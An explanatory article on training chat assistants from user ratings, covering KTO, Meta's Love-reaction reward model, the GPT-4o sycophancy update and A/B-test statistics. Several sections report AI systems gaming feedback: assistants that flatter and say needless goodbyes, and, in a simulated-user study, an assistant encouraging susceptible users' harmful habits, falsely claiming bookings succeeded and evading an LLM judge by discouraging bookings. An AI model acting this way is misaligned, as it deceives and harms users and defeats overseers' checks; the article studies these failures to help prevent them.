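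The weights matter when one kind of rating is much more common. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. A company with 400 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs could set *λ<sub>U</sub>*, the weight on each thumbs-down, to 1 and *λ<sub>D</sub>*, the weight on each thumbs-up, to between 1.5 and 2.25. If avoiding bad answers is more important, as with toxic language, it could give thumbs-downs more total weight. The weights balance only the totals, so the company still needs response propensities to correct for which answers users choose to rate.

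### Training without pairs

KTO did better than DPO in several tests, even with half as much data. In one, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B on preference pairs. For KTO, they split each pair into one good and one bad answer, and they also tried keeping only one answer from each pair.

| Training | School mathematics problems solved | Difficult reasoning tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
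| Examples only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, both answers | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |

DPO and KTO differed by less than a percentage point on a general knowledge test and a programming test. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and gave the rest more weight. An imbalance between thumbs up and thumbs down is therefore not an obstacle to training in itself.

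These labels, however, came from existing collections of preferences rather than from users' thumbs, and a "bad" answer was one that had lost a comparison. The results show that training can work without pairs, but they are little evidence of whether real thumbs are accurate enough to learn from. Liu and colleagues used KTO with real users' feedback, but they took it from what people wrote in chats.

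### Meta's reward model for Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on real ratings. Users of the assistant Meta AI can press and hold a response and select a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of responses receive one.

Researchers at Meta chose Love reactions over thumbs partly because Love reactions best predicted whether new users would return in their second week. When the share of first-day responses that a user loved was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs. These are correlations, and people who already like the assistant may both give more Love reactions and come back more often.

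The team then trained a reward model on a million responses. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label of 1 if the user had reacted with a heart or 0 if not. The model, based on the small Llama3-8B, minimised the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$L=-s\log \hat p-(1-s)\log(1-\hat p)$$

where *s* is the label and *p̂* the predicted probability of a Love reaction. If the model predicts 20% and the user gives a heart, the loss is 1.61. If the user doesn't, it is 0.22.

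A response that gets no reaction is labeled negative here, even if it delighted a user who never uses reactions. The model therefore predicts a mixture of how much people like a response and how readily they react to it. Training an assistant on the model's scores can raise either one.

On 5,000 later conversations, the model reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a random response with a heart above a random response without one 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations. Hearts were common in companionship and personal writing, so a model could do well on this test by recognising emotional conversations, even if it couldn't identify the better of two answers to the same prompt.

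Han and colleagues tested that ability separately, on public data from paid annotators. They trained one reward model on pairs of answers and another on single answers labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When both models had to choose between two answers to the same prompt, the one trained on single answers was only about 3% less accurate, and the gap shrank with more data. This suggests that training on single answers loses little accuracy. The experiment didn't cover Love reactions, which depend much more on the mood of a conversation. Meta inspected its Love model and found it poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

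### What a predicted 50% means

In the raw data, one response in 1,000 had a heart. Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in the reward model's training data. The model can then learn from many more hearts, but its predictions become far too high for the real service.

Suppose it gives a response a 50% chance of a heart, which is odds of 1 to 1. On the service there are 111 times as many negatives per positive as in the training data, so the true odds are 111 times lower:

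$$\text{true odds}=1\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.10/0.90}=\frac{1}{111}\qquad\qquad \text{true probability}=\frac{1}{112}\approx 0.9\%$$

Only 0.9% of such responses will get a heart, but that is about nine times the average rate. The calculation assumes that Meta sampled at random within each group and that the model's predictions fit its training data well.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so a company can skip it when it only wants to pick the best of several answers. The correction matters when someone reads a score as a forecast or averages it with probabilities from another model.

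### Three training runs

Meta next used the reward model and two others to train a larger assistant based on Llama3-70B. The second reward model had learned from annotators which answers are helpful, and the third had learned to detect unsafe ones. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

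The three runs differed only in the weight of the Love score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three assistants and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Result | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
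| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts that test safety | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 28% increase is much more certain than the 9.7% increase, which has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and give many love reactions.

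Han and colleagues put the fall in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The most Love-optimised assistant's score fell by 0.25, which means that annotators should prefer its answer to the original's about 44% of the time, compared with about 48% for the moderate version and 50% if the two were equally helpful. These are the helpfulness model's predictions, and a direct comparison by annotators would be better evidence.

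Han and colleagues point out that adding a third goal leaves less training effort for the other two, which may explain part of the loss. With a Love weight of 0.3, helpfulness makes up 54% of the total weight instead of 70%. A fourth run with the same reduction in the helpfulness weight but no Love score would have shown how much of the loss came from the reactions themselves.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The length of the answers hardly changed, so the rise in love reactions did not come from longer answers.

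### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

People often thank an assistant for a pleasant conversation by giving a heart to its last response, which is usually a farewell. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model learned to give farewells high scores.

But users who put a heart on a goodbye were usually pleased by something earlier in the conversation. Someone who got good advice about a job interview may have put the heart on "Good luck, bye!" because it was the last message on the screen. The reward model could learn only that goodbyes tended to get hearts. When the assistant wrote four answers and one of them closed the conversation warmly, that answer tended to score highest, even if the user had more to ask.

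Some conversations with the version that had the highest Love weight became absurd. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant wished them well and said goodbye each time. Even the moderate version answered one user's greeting with a farewell. Both versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

The goodbyes account for only a small part of the increase in Love reactions. If they still attracted twice the average number, raising their share of responses from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase Love reactions by about 2%, far less than the 28% Meta measured. The rest probably came from the warmer tone and other changes that are harder to count. "Bye" is useful mainly as a warning sign because a search for one word can find it, while a slight increase in flattery would be much harder to notice.

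### Thumbs in Meta's character chatbots

Meta was more cautious about user feedback on its chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the developers trained models to predict signals including thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, Love reactions and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. But their main reward model learned from trained annotators' judgments, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

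The thumbs-up model mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which chatbot versions were better. Still, the developers decided that none of the models based on user signals were suitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They found four problems:

- Users often skip the thumbs when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then rate the final answer. The reward model therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
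- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. The developers compare the resulting flattery to that of the GPT-4o update for which OpenAI partly blamed a thumbs-based reward.
- The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict ratings by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
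- A user who was already happy before the latest answer is likely to approve of it too, so the reward model pays too much attention to the earlier conversation.

The first two problems are consistent with the Love experiment, in which the assistant asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. They also give companies a reason to test a reward model on several answers to the same prompt, written at the same point in a conversation, so that neither the topic nor the user's mood can explain the differences in score.

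The developers used the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help choose training examples. Before training each new version, they had existing models write several answers to prompts from real users. The annotators' reward model scored the answers, the thumbs-up and continuation models provided additional scores, and the best answers became training examples if they scored high enough. The chatbot learns to copy this fixed set of good answers, so it can't keep finding new ways to raise the predicted number of thumbs-ups.

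Seven of the eight versions released this way increased users' engagement. That doesn't show that the thumbs-up score helped, because the developers changed many other things at the same time and report no comparison with and without it. The score mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model, so it may have added little.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

An assistant that maximises approval could do worse than annoy users with excessive goodbyes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users in four settings.

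| Setting | Simulated situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
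| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree, however extreme the views |

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 openings for these conversations. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. After it answered, another language model played the user and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the assistant on them with KTO. They then collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

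The assistant began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The assistant called the plan "a clever one" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training.

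In the first experiments, every therapy user gave high ratings to answers that encouraged bad habits, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore had most users rate such answers low and only a minority rate them high. Even when this susceptible minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

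At first, the assistant could recognise susceptible users from a description of their character, for example as gullible and dependent on the chatbot. Without that description, it still learned to tell users apart when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others blue. In another test, the openings were identical, and the assistant could identify susceptible users only from their next message. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in these follow-up tests were susceptible, so the tests don't show how well such subtle clues would work when only 2% of users are susceptible.

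Having mostly sensible ratings offers little protection here. KTO favours the majority when people disagree about the same answer to the same prompt, but if a prompt reveals something about the user, the assistant can learn separate behaviour for each group. In a post of the same title, the researchers argue that the number of ratings from susceptible users matters more than their share. If such users gave 2% of the 60,000 thumbs a service collects each day, that would be 1,200 ratings.

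Such targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original. The tests didn't contain the clues that set off its harmful answers. To detect the behaviour, a company would have to examine conversations like those in its training data, separately for different kinds of user.

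### Safety data and a second model as judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in some settings, even when those examples made up to 75% of the data. The therapy assistant also scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests while remaining harmful, so adding safety data could give developers false confidence.

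The second was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected answers as thumbs-downs. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the therapy and politics settings, filtering failed because the judge recognised most of the harmful answers but missed some milder ones, and the assistant learned from those. If users consistently prefer slightly indulgent advice to sensible advice, training can make the assistant more indulgent than any example it has seen. By the end of the therapy training, the judge was rejecting nearly every conversation.

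In the booking setting, the judge caught the lies about successful bookings. The assistant then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the failed booking. This may be more dangerous than the lies, because a traveller would eventually discover a missing ticket but might never suspect the advice to stay at home.

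A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore needs to delete the worst examples and also check whether the remaining ratings consistently favour the more indulgent of two acceptable answers.

### How far the simulations apply to real users

One objection is that a language model played the users and may reward things that few people would. The researchers also wrote the instructions that determined which users were susceptible. They concede that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and users who have a good experience after taking harmful advice.

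Williams and colleagues mainly reply that the users don't have to be typical. If even a few real people reward harmful answers, an assistant could learn to target them. They expect this because some users want their opinions confirmed and others rate an answer before its bad effects appear. Users also can't see everything an assistant does, and hostile raters may reward harmful answers on purpose. They add that repeatedly releasing such assistants to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

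The reply is convincing about what could happen, and real ratings give it some support. Among the Claude conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied, those in which users had apparently come to believe something false got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But we can't estimate from the simulations how often real thumbs would produce manipulation. In most settings, a single language model played every user, so the ratings were probably much more consistent than people's. It also rated every conversation, whereas real users rate very few. Noise and missing ratings might hide the pattern that the assistant exploited, especially if it came from only 2% of users.

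Meta's Love experiment used real reactions and found a milder problem. The assistant also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the experiment isn't a direct test of the simulations. Han and colleagues measured safety with prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, which could miss harm aimed at a small group of users. To look for such harm, they could have compared how the three assistants answered people who asked for approval of a bad decision.

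### What the safeguards achieved

The simplest safeguard in Meta's Love experiment was to try several weights and choose a moderate one. At a weight of 0.1, the assistant didn't get stuck saying goodbye, and helpfulness fell only slightly. But "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the original, and the gain in Love reactions was small. Each run also used 256 high-end processors for one to two days, so a company can't try every weight. Comparing weights also helps only with side effects that someone measures.

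Han and colleagues added a separate safety reward because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. They had first tried to remove examples that would teach the Love model to penalise such refusals, but this made little difference. Even with the safety reward, unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to nearly 13%. Tripling the Love weight didn't make this worse, which suggests that the safety reward limited the damage, but measuring by how much would require a run without it.

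All three runs penalized the assistant for drifting from its original version, but this didn't prevent the goodbyes. Han and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a stricter constraint that would count a high Love score only if the helpfulness score was also high. This addresses a weakness in their method, which gave each reward model its own prompts, so an unnecessary goodbye to a Love prompt didn't lower the assistant's helpfulness score. With the constraint, a farewell in reply to "hello" would earn nothing, but one at the natural end of a conversation could still count.

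Removing a bias from the reward model may not keep it out of the chatbot. The *CharacterFlywheel* developers once hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. The developers now also clean up those messages before training.

The developers also limit how far training may raise the reward. Their twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model based on conversations with the public, but in only 43.7% according to one based on internal conversations. When Meta released it, active users' engagement with the chatbots fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and increased engagement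 again. That is encouraging, but the limit is based largely on one failed version, and the reward models were trained on annotators' judgments, so a company that trains on thumbs would need to find its own limit.

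## Comparing versions and deciding on a release

A company with a new version of its assistant or translation system usually compares it with the old one in an A/B test before releasing it to everyone. If the new version gets more positive ratings, the company has to check that the difference is too large to be due to chance and doesn't just reflect a change in which users leave ratings.

### Working through Meta's test

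Han and colleagues published enough figures from Meta's test of Love reactions for anyone to repeat the calculation. The original assistant received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. The version trained with a moderate weight on hearts received 1,097, and the version with the highest weight received 1,280. To see whether chance could explain a difference, they divided it by its standard error:

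$$z=\frac{p_t-p_c}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)/N}}$$

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* and *p<sub>c</sub>* are the shares of responses with a heart under the new and original versions, *p̄* is the average of the two, and *N* is the number of prompts per version. For the moderate version, *z* is 0.000097 / 0.0000458, or 2.1. When ratings are this rare, a shortcut is to divide the difference in the number of hearts by the square root of their total. That gives 97 / √2,097 = 2.1 for the moderate version and 280 / √2,280 = 5.9 for the other.

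By convention, a difference is significant if *z* is above 1.96, because two equally popular versions would differ by that much only 5% of the time. They would produce a *z* of at least 2.1 about 3.4% of the time and at least 5.9 about four times in a billion, so the moderate version only just passes. Meta compared two new versions with the original, which created two chances of a false positive. A common correction is to halve the limit to 2.5%, and the moderate version would fail that stricter test.

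### One user, many prompts

The formula treats every prompt as independent, so a few users who give many hearts can distort the result. Suppose that in each group 980 users give one heart each and two give ten each. For rare ratings, the variance increases by a factor of roughly the sum of each user's squared number of hearts, divided by the total number of hearts, which is (980 + 100 + 100) / 1,000, or 1.18. The standard error increases by a factor of the square root of 1.18, so the moderate version's *z* falls from 2.12 to 1.95 and the result is no longer significant.

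Statisticians call this clustering, and they usually write the inflation of the variance as

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of prompts per user and *ρ* is the correlation between the ratings of two prompts from the same user. The moderate version's result stops being significant when *D* exceeds about 1.17. If everyone sends 20 prompts, a correlation of 0.009 is enough. The 28% increase would survive until *D* reached about 9, which would take a correlation of 0.42. Han and colleagues give the number of prompts but not the number of users, so the smaller increase is best read as unproven.

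An analyst can allow for heavy users by analysing users instead of prompts. One way is to draw users at random from each group, with replacement, until the new groups are as large as the originals, then recalculate the difference between them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The company can also run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. If it runs many of these tests and much more than 5% show significant differences, the standard errors are too small.

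The rate of hearts per prompt can also change simply because a new version changes how many prompts people send. Suppose 1,000 users send 10,000 prompts and give ten hearts, a rate of 0.1%. A new version ends conversations early, so 1,000 similar users send only 8,000 prompts but still give ten hearts. The rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, although the number of hearts is the same. Meta's heart-trained versions did tend to close conversations, so hearts per user would have been a useful second figure.

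### How large a test has to be

A company should decide on the size of a test before starting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, it needs this many prompts per version:

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)\bigr]}{(p_t-p_c)^2}$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With a baseline of 0.1%, the formula gives the following numbers.

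| True increase in hearts | Prompts per version | If clustering doubles the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 230,000 | 460,000 |
| 9.7% | 1.75 million | 3.5 million |
| 5% | 6.4 million | 12.9 million |
| 2% | 40 million | 79 million |

With one million prompts per version, Meta had only a 56% chance of detecting a true increase of 9.7%, even without clustering. Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. If the true increase were 9.7% and Meta repeated this test many times, the significant results would show an average increase of about 13%.

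The test needs far fewer prompts when users rate responses more often. If users rated 1% of responses instead of 0.1%, about 173,000 prompts per version would be enough to detect a 9.7% increase.

### Predicting ratings before release

An A/B test exposes users to a version that may be bad. Meta tried to predict the result in advance with the reward model it had trained on hearts. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests.

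Even allowing for the small sample of ten versions, the true correlation is probably between 0.80 and 0.99. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score alone to block any version that would reduce hearts. They warn that other signals are harder to predict, especially long-term ones such as whether users come back.

None of the ten versions had been trained to get more hearts. Training a model to raise a score can make the score a worse predictor, so the three versions in the later experiment are a harder test. Their average scores were 0.0221, 0.0260 and 0.0293, and the number of hearts rose in the same order, so the reward model had correctly predicted which version would get the most. That version also kept saying goodbye to a user who typed gibberish, and a company that relied on the score alone would have released the worst of the three assistants. Han and colleagues recommend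 using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

### Returning users

Meta's other argument for hearts was that they correlated with whether users came back. After adjusting for first-day use of the assistant, Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14.

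Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average share. Meta's most successful version raised the share from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. If 30% of new users normally came back, about one more in 22,000 would do so. The correlation helps show that hearts indicate satisfaction, but it gives almost no reason to expect that collecting more of them will keep users.

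Return visits don't prove that an assistant has served someone well, because people also come back to one that flatters them or leaves a job unfinished. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it does make heavy use a poor measure of benefit.

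### Votes on public comparison sites

Companies also cite rankings from public sites. On the best known, LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site favoured large companies, which could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will be about two standard errors above their true level. LMArena replied that any company could submit versions for testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others.

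The same spring, Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. People who cast such votes are often trying out models rather than doing a task of their own, so their votes are weaker evidence about a product than ratings from its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

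The best-documented case of a company misjudging its ratings is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. As usual, engineers had tested these changes separately before combining them.

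OpenAI then ran automatic tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and had experienced staff talk to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". It also ran a small A/B test, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The automatic test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

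Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that this version, which employees called HH, was one of a handful of candidates. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their investigation. In the A/B test, HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

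The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it, although the company's published principles already discouraged flattery and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers gave the good numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

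The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

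Reverting to the previous version, from March, wasn't safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that compares each version only with the one before can miss this gradual drift. If five updates in a row each made flattering answers 10% more common, each update might look harmless, but the total increase would be 61%.

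### How far the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation three days later was more cautious. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes might have contributed in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

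Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer as long as user feedback has less than a third of the total weight. Two changes that each raise that share from zero to a fifth would both look safe when tested alone, but together they would raise it to two-fifths, and training would begin to favour the flattering answer.

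Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, a comparison that ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. Training on these choices may help explain why the March version was also sycophantic, before OpenAI added the thumbs signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* instead cites an OpenAI designer who attributed the behaviour to a system message with unintended effects.

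OpenAI could have separated these causes by training three more versions, each without one of the main changes, and testing all of them for sycophancy. It hasn't published such a comparison. The thumbs signal very probably contributed, since it is known to favour agreeable answers, but nobody outside the company can say whether the update would have been acceptable without it.

### Why the A/B test gave the wrong answer

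One explanation is that people enjoy flattery in small amounts. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that a flattering answer wins a single comparison but becomes annoying when every answer flatters. This would explain why choices between two answers misled OpenAI. It explains the A/B test less well, since people there met the new personality in every conversation and still returned more often.

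The test may also have been right about what most users liked. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and many people later turned out to be attached to GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that Altman promised within days to bring it back. By early 2026, just before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). That could still be about 100,000 people. On this view, the A/B test measured approval correctly, but OpenAI was wrong to treat approval as proof that the model was good for people.

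A small test would also have missed rare but serious harm. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users per version would include about seven such people in each group. If a new version doubled the number to 14, *z* would be only 7 / √21, or 1.5. Detecting the doubling with 80% power would take about 34,000 users per version. It would also require searching conversations for signs of distress, which OpenAI wasn't yet doing at the time of the April update.

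### What OpenAI has said and done since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let interested users opt in to an early trial. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It doesn't explain what changed or how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now have. It also confirms that OpenAI still tracks whether users return, but acknowledges that spending less time in the product can mean the product worked.

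The clearest evidence of a change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, based on a random sample of answers that didn't depend on who chose to rate. But OpenAI trained the model to lower such a score and doesn't say in the card whether an independent grader did the testing. This matters because a model can learn to avoid only the flattery that its grader detects.

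OpenAI trained GPT-5's router, which chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, partly on users' preferences and on when they switched models. After people complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it friendlier. In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures.

Such a claim depends on the size of the test. Suppose graders find sycophancy in 100 of 2,000 answers from the old version and 110 of 2,000 from the new one. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the true rate could have risen by as much as 1.9 percentage points, from 5% to nearly 7%. A company should therefore decide in advance how large an increase it would tolerate, and release the new version only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit.

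Companies still face commercial pressure when they make these decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI has also used complaints in a way that doesn't reward flattery. When it announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The user only points to a possible mistake, and a separate check is used to determine whether the new answer is accurate. A company that copies this method should have the old version answer the same prompts again. Users flagged those conversations because the first answer seemed wrong, so a second attempt will often be better even from an unchanged model.

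### A release checklist

The checks below combine ratings with evidence that users can't give when they rate an output. A small company can use smaller samples but should keep every kind of check.

1. **Write the rules first.** Before the test starts, record which rating you will compare, the smallest change that matters, the number of users and the results that would stop the release. Don't end the test early because the numbers look good, since repeated checking gives chance more opportunities to produce a false success.
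2. **Compare the ratings by user.** Report thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs separately, per prompt and per user, with confidence intervals that allow for heavy users. Include ratings that you requested at random, in case the new version has changed who volunteers them.
3. **Test for sycophancy.** Ask the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the assistant changes its answer to agree. Add bad plans that deserve an objection. Report the results by topic, because an average can hide the worst areas: in figures from Anthropic that Simon Willison quotes, sycophancy appeared in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. For a translation service, replace this check with one for fluent mistranslations.
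4. **Use long conversations in the real product.** *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)*, an audit of ChatGPT, used conversations of 20 turns and compared the chat app with the version offered to developers. The same developer version behaved in the opposite way two months later, so repeat the tests after release.
5. **Have experts read the answers.** Give them a random sample from both versions without saying which is which, plus the new version's highest-rated answers, where flattery is most likely to show. Let them block the release. If managers overrule them, they should record the reason.
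6. **Measure what happened later.** Ask a random group for a second rating after a delay that suits the task. Keep a small group on the old version for several months to see whether any benefit lasts.
7. **Test the final combination.** If you trained on user ratings, train a second version without them and put both through every check. Also compare the new version with a fixed one from a year ago, to catch gradual drift.
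8. **Release in stages.** Start with a few per cent of users and look for rare harms as the number grows. Keep an earlier version ready that has passed the same sycophancy tests, so that a rollback doesn't restore the problem.
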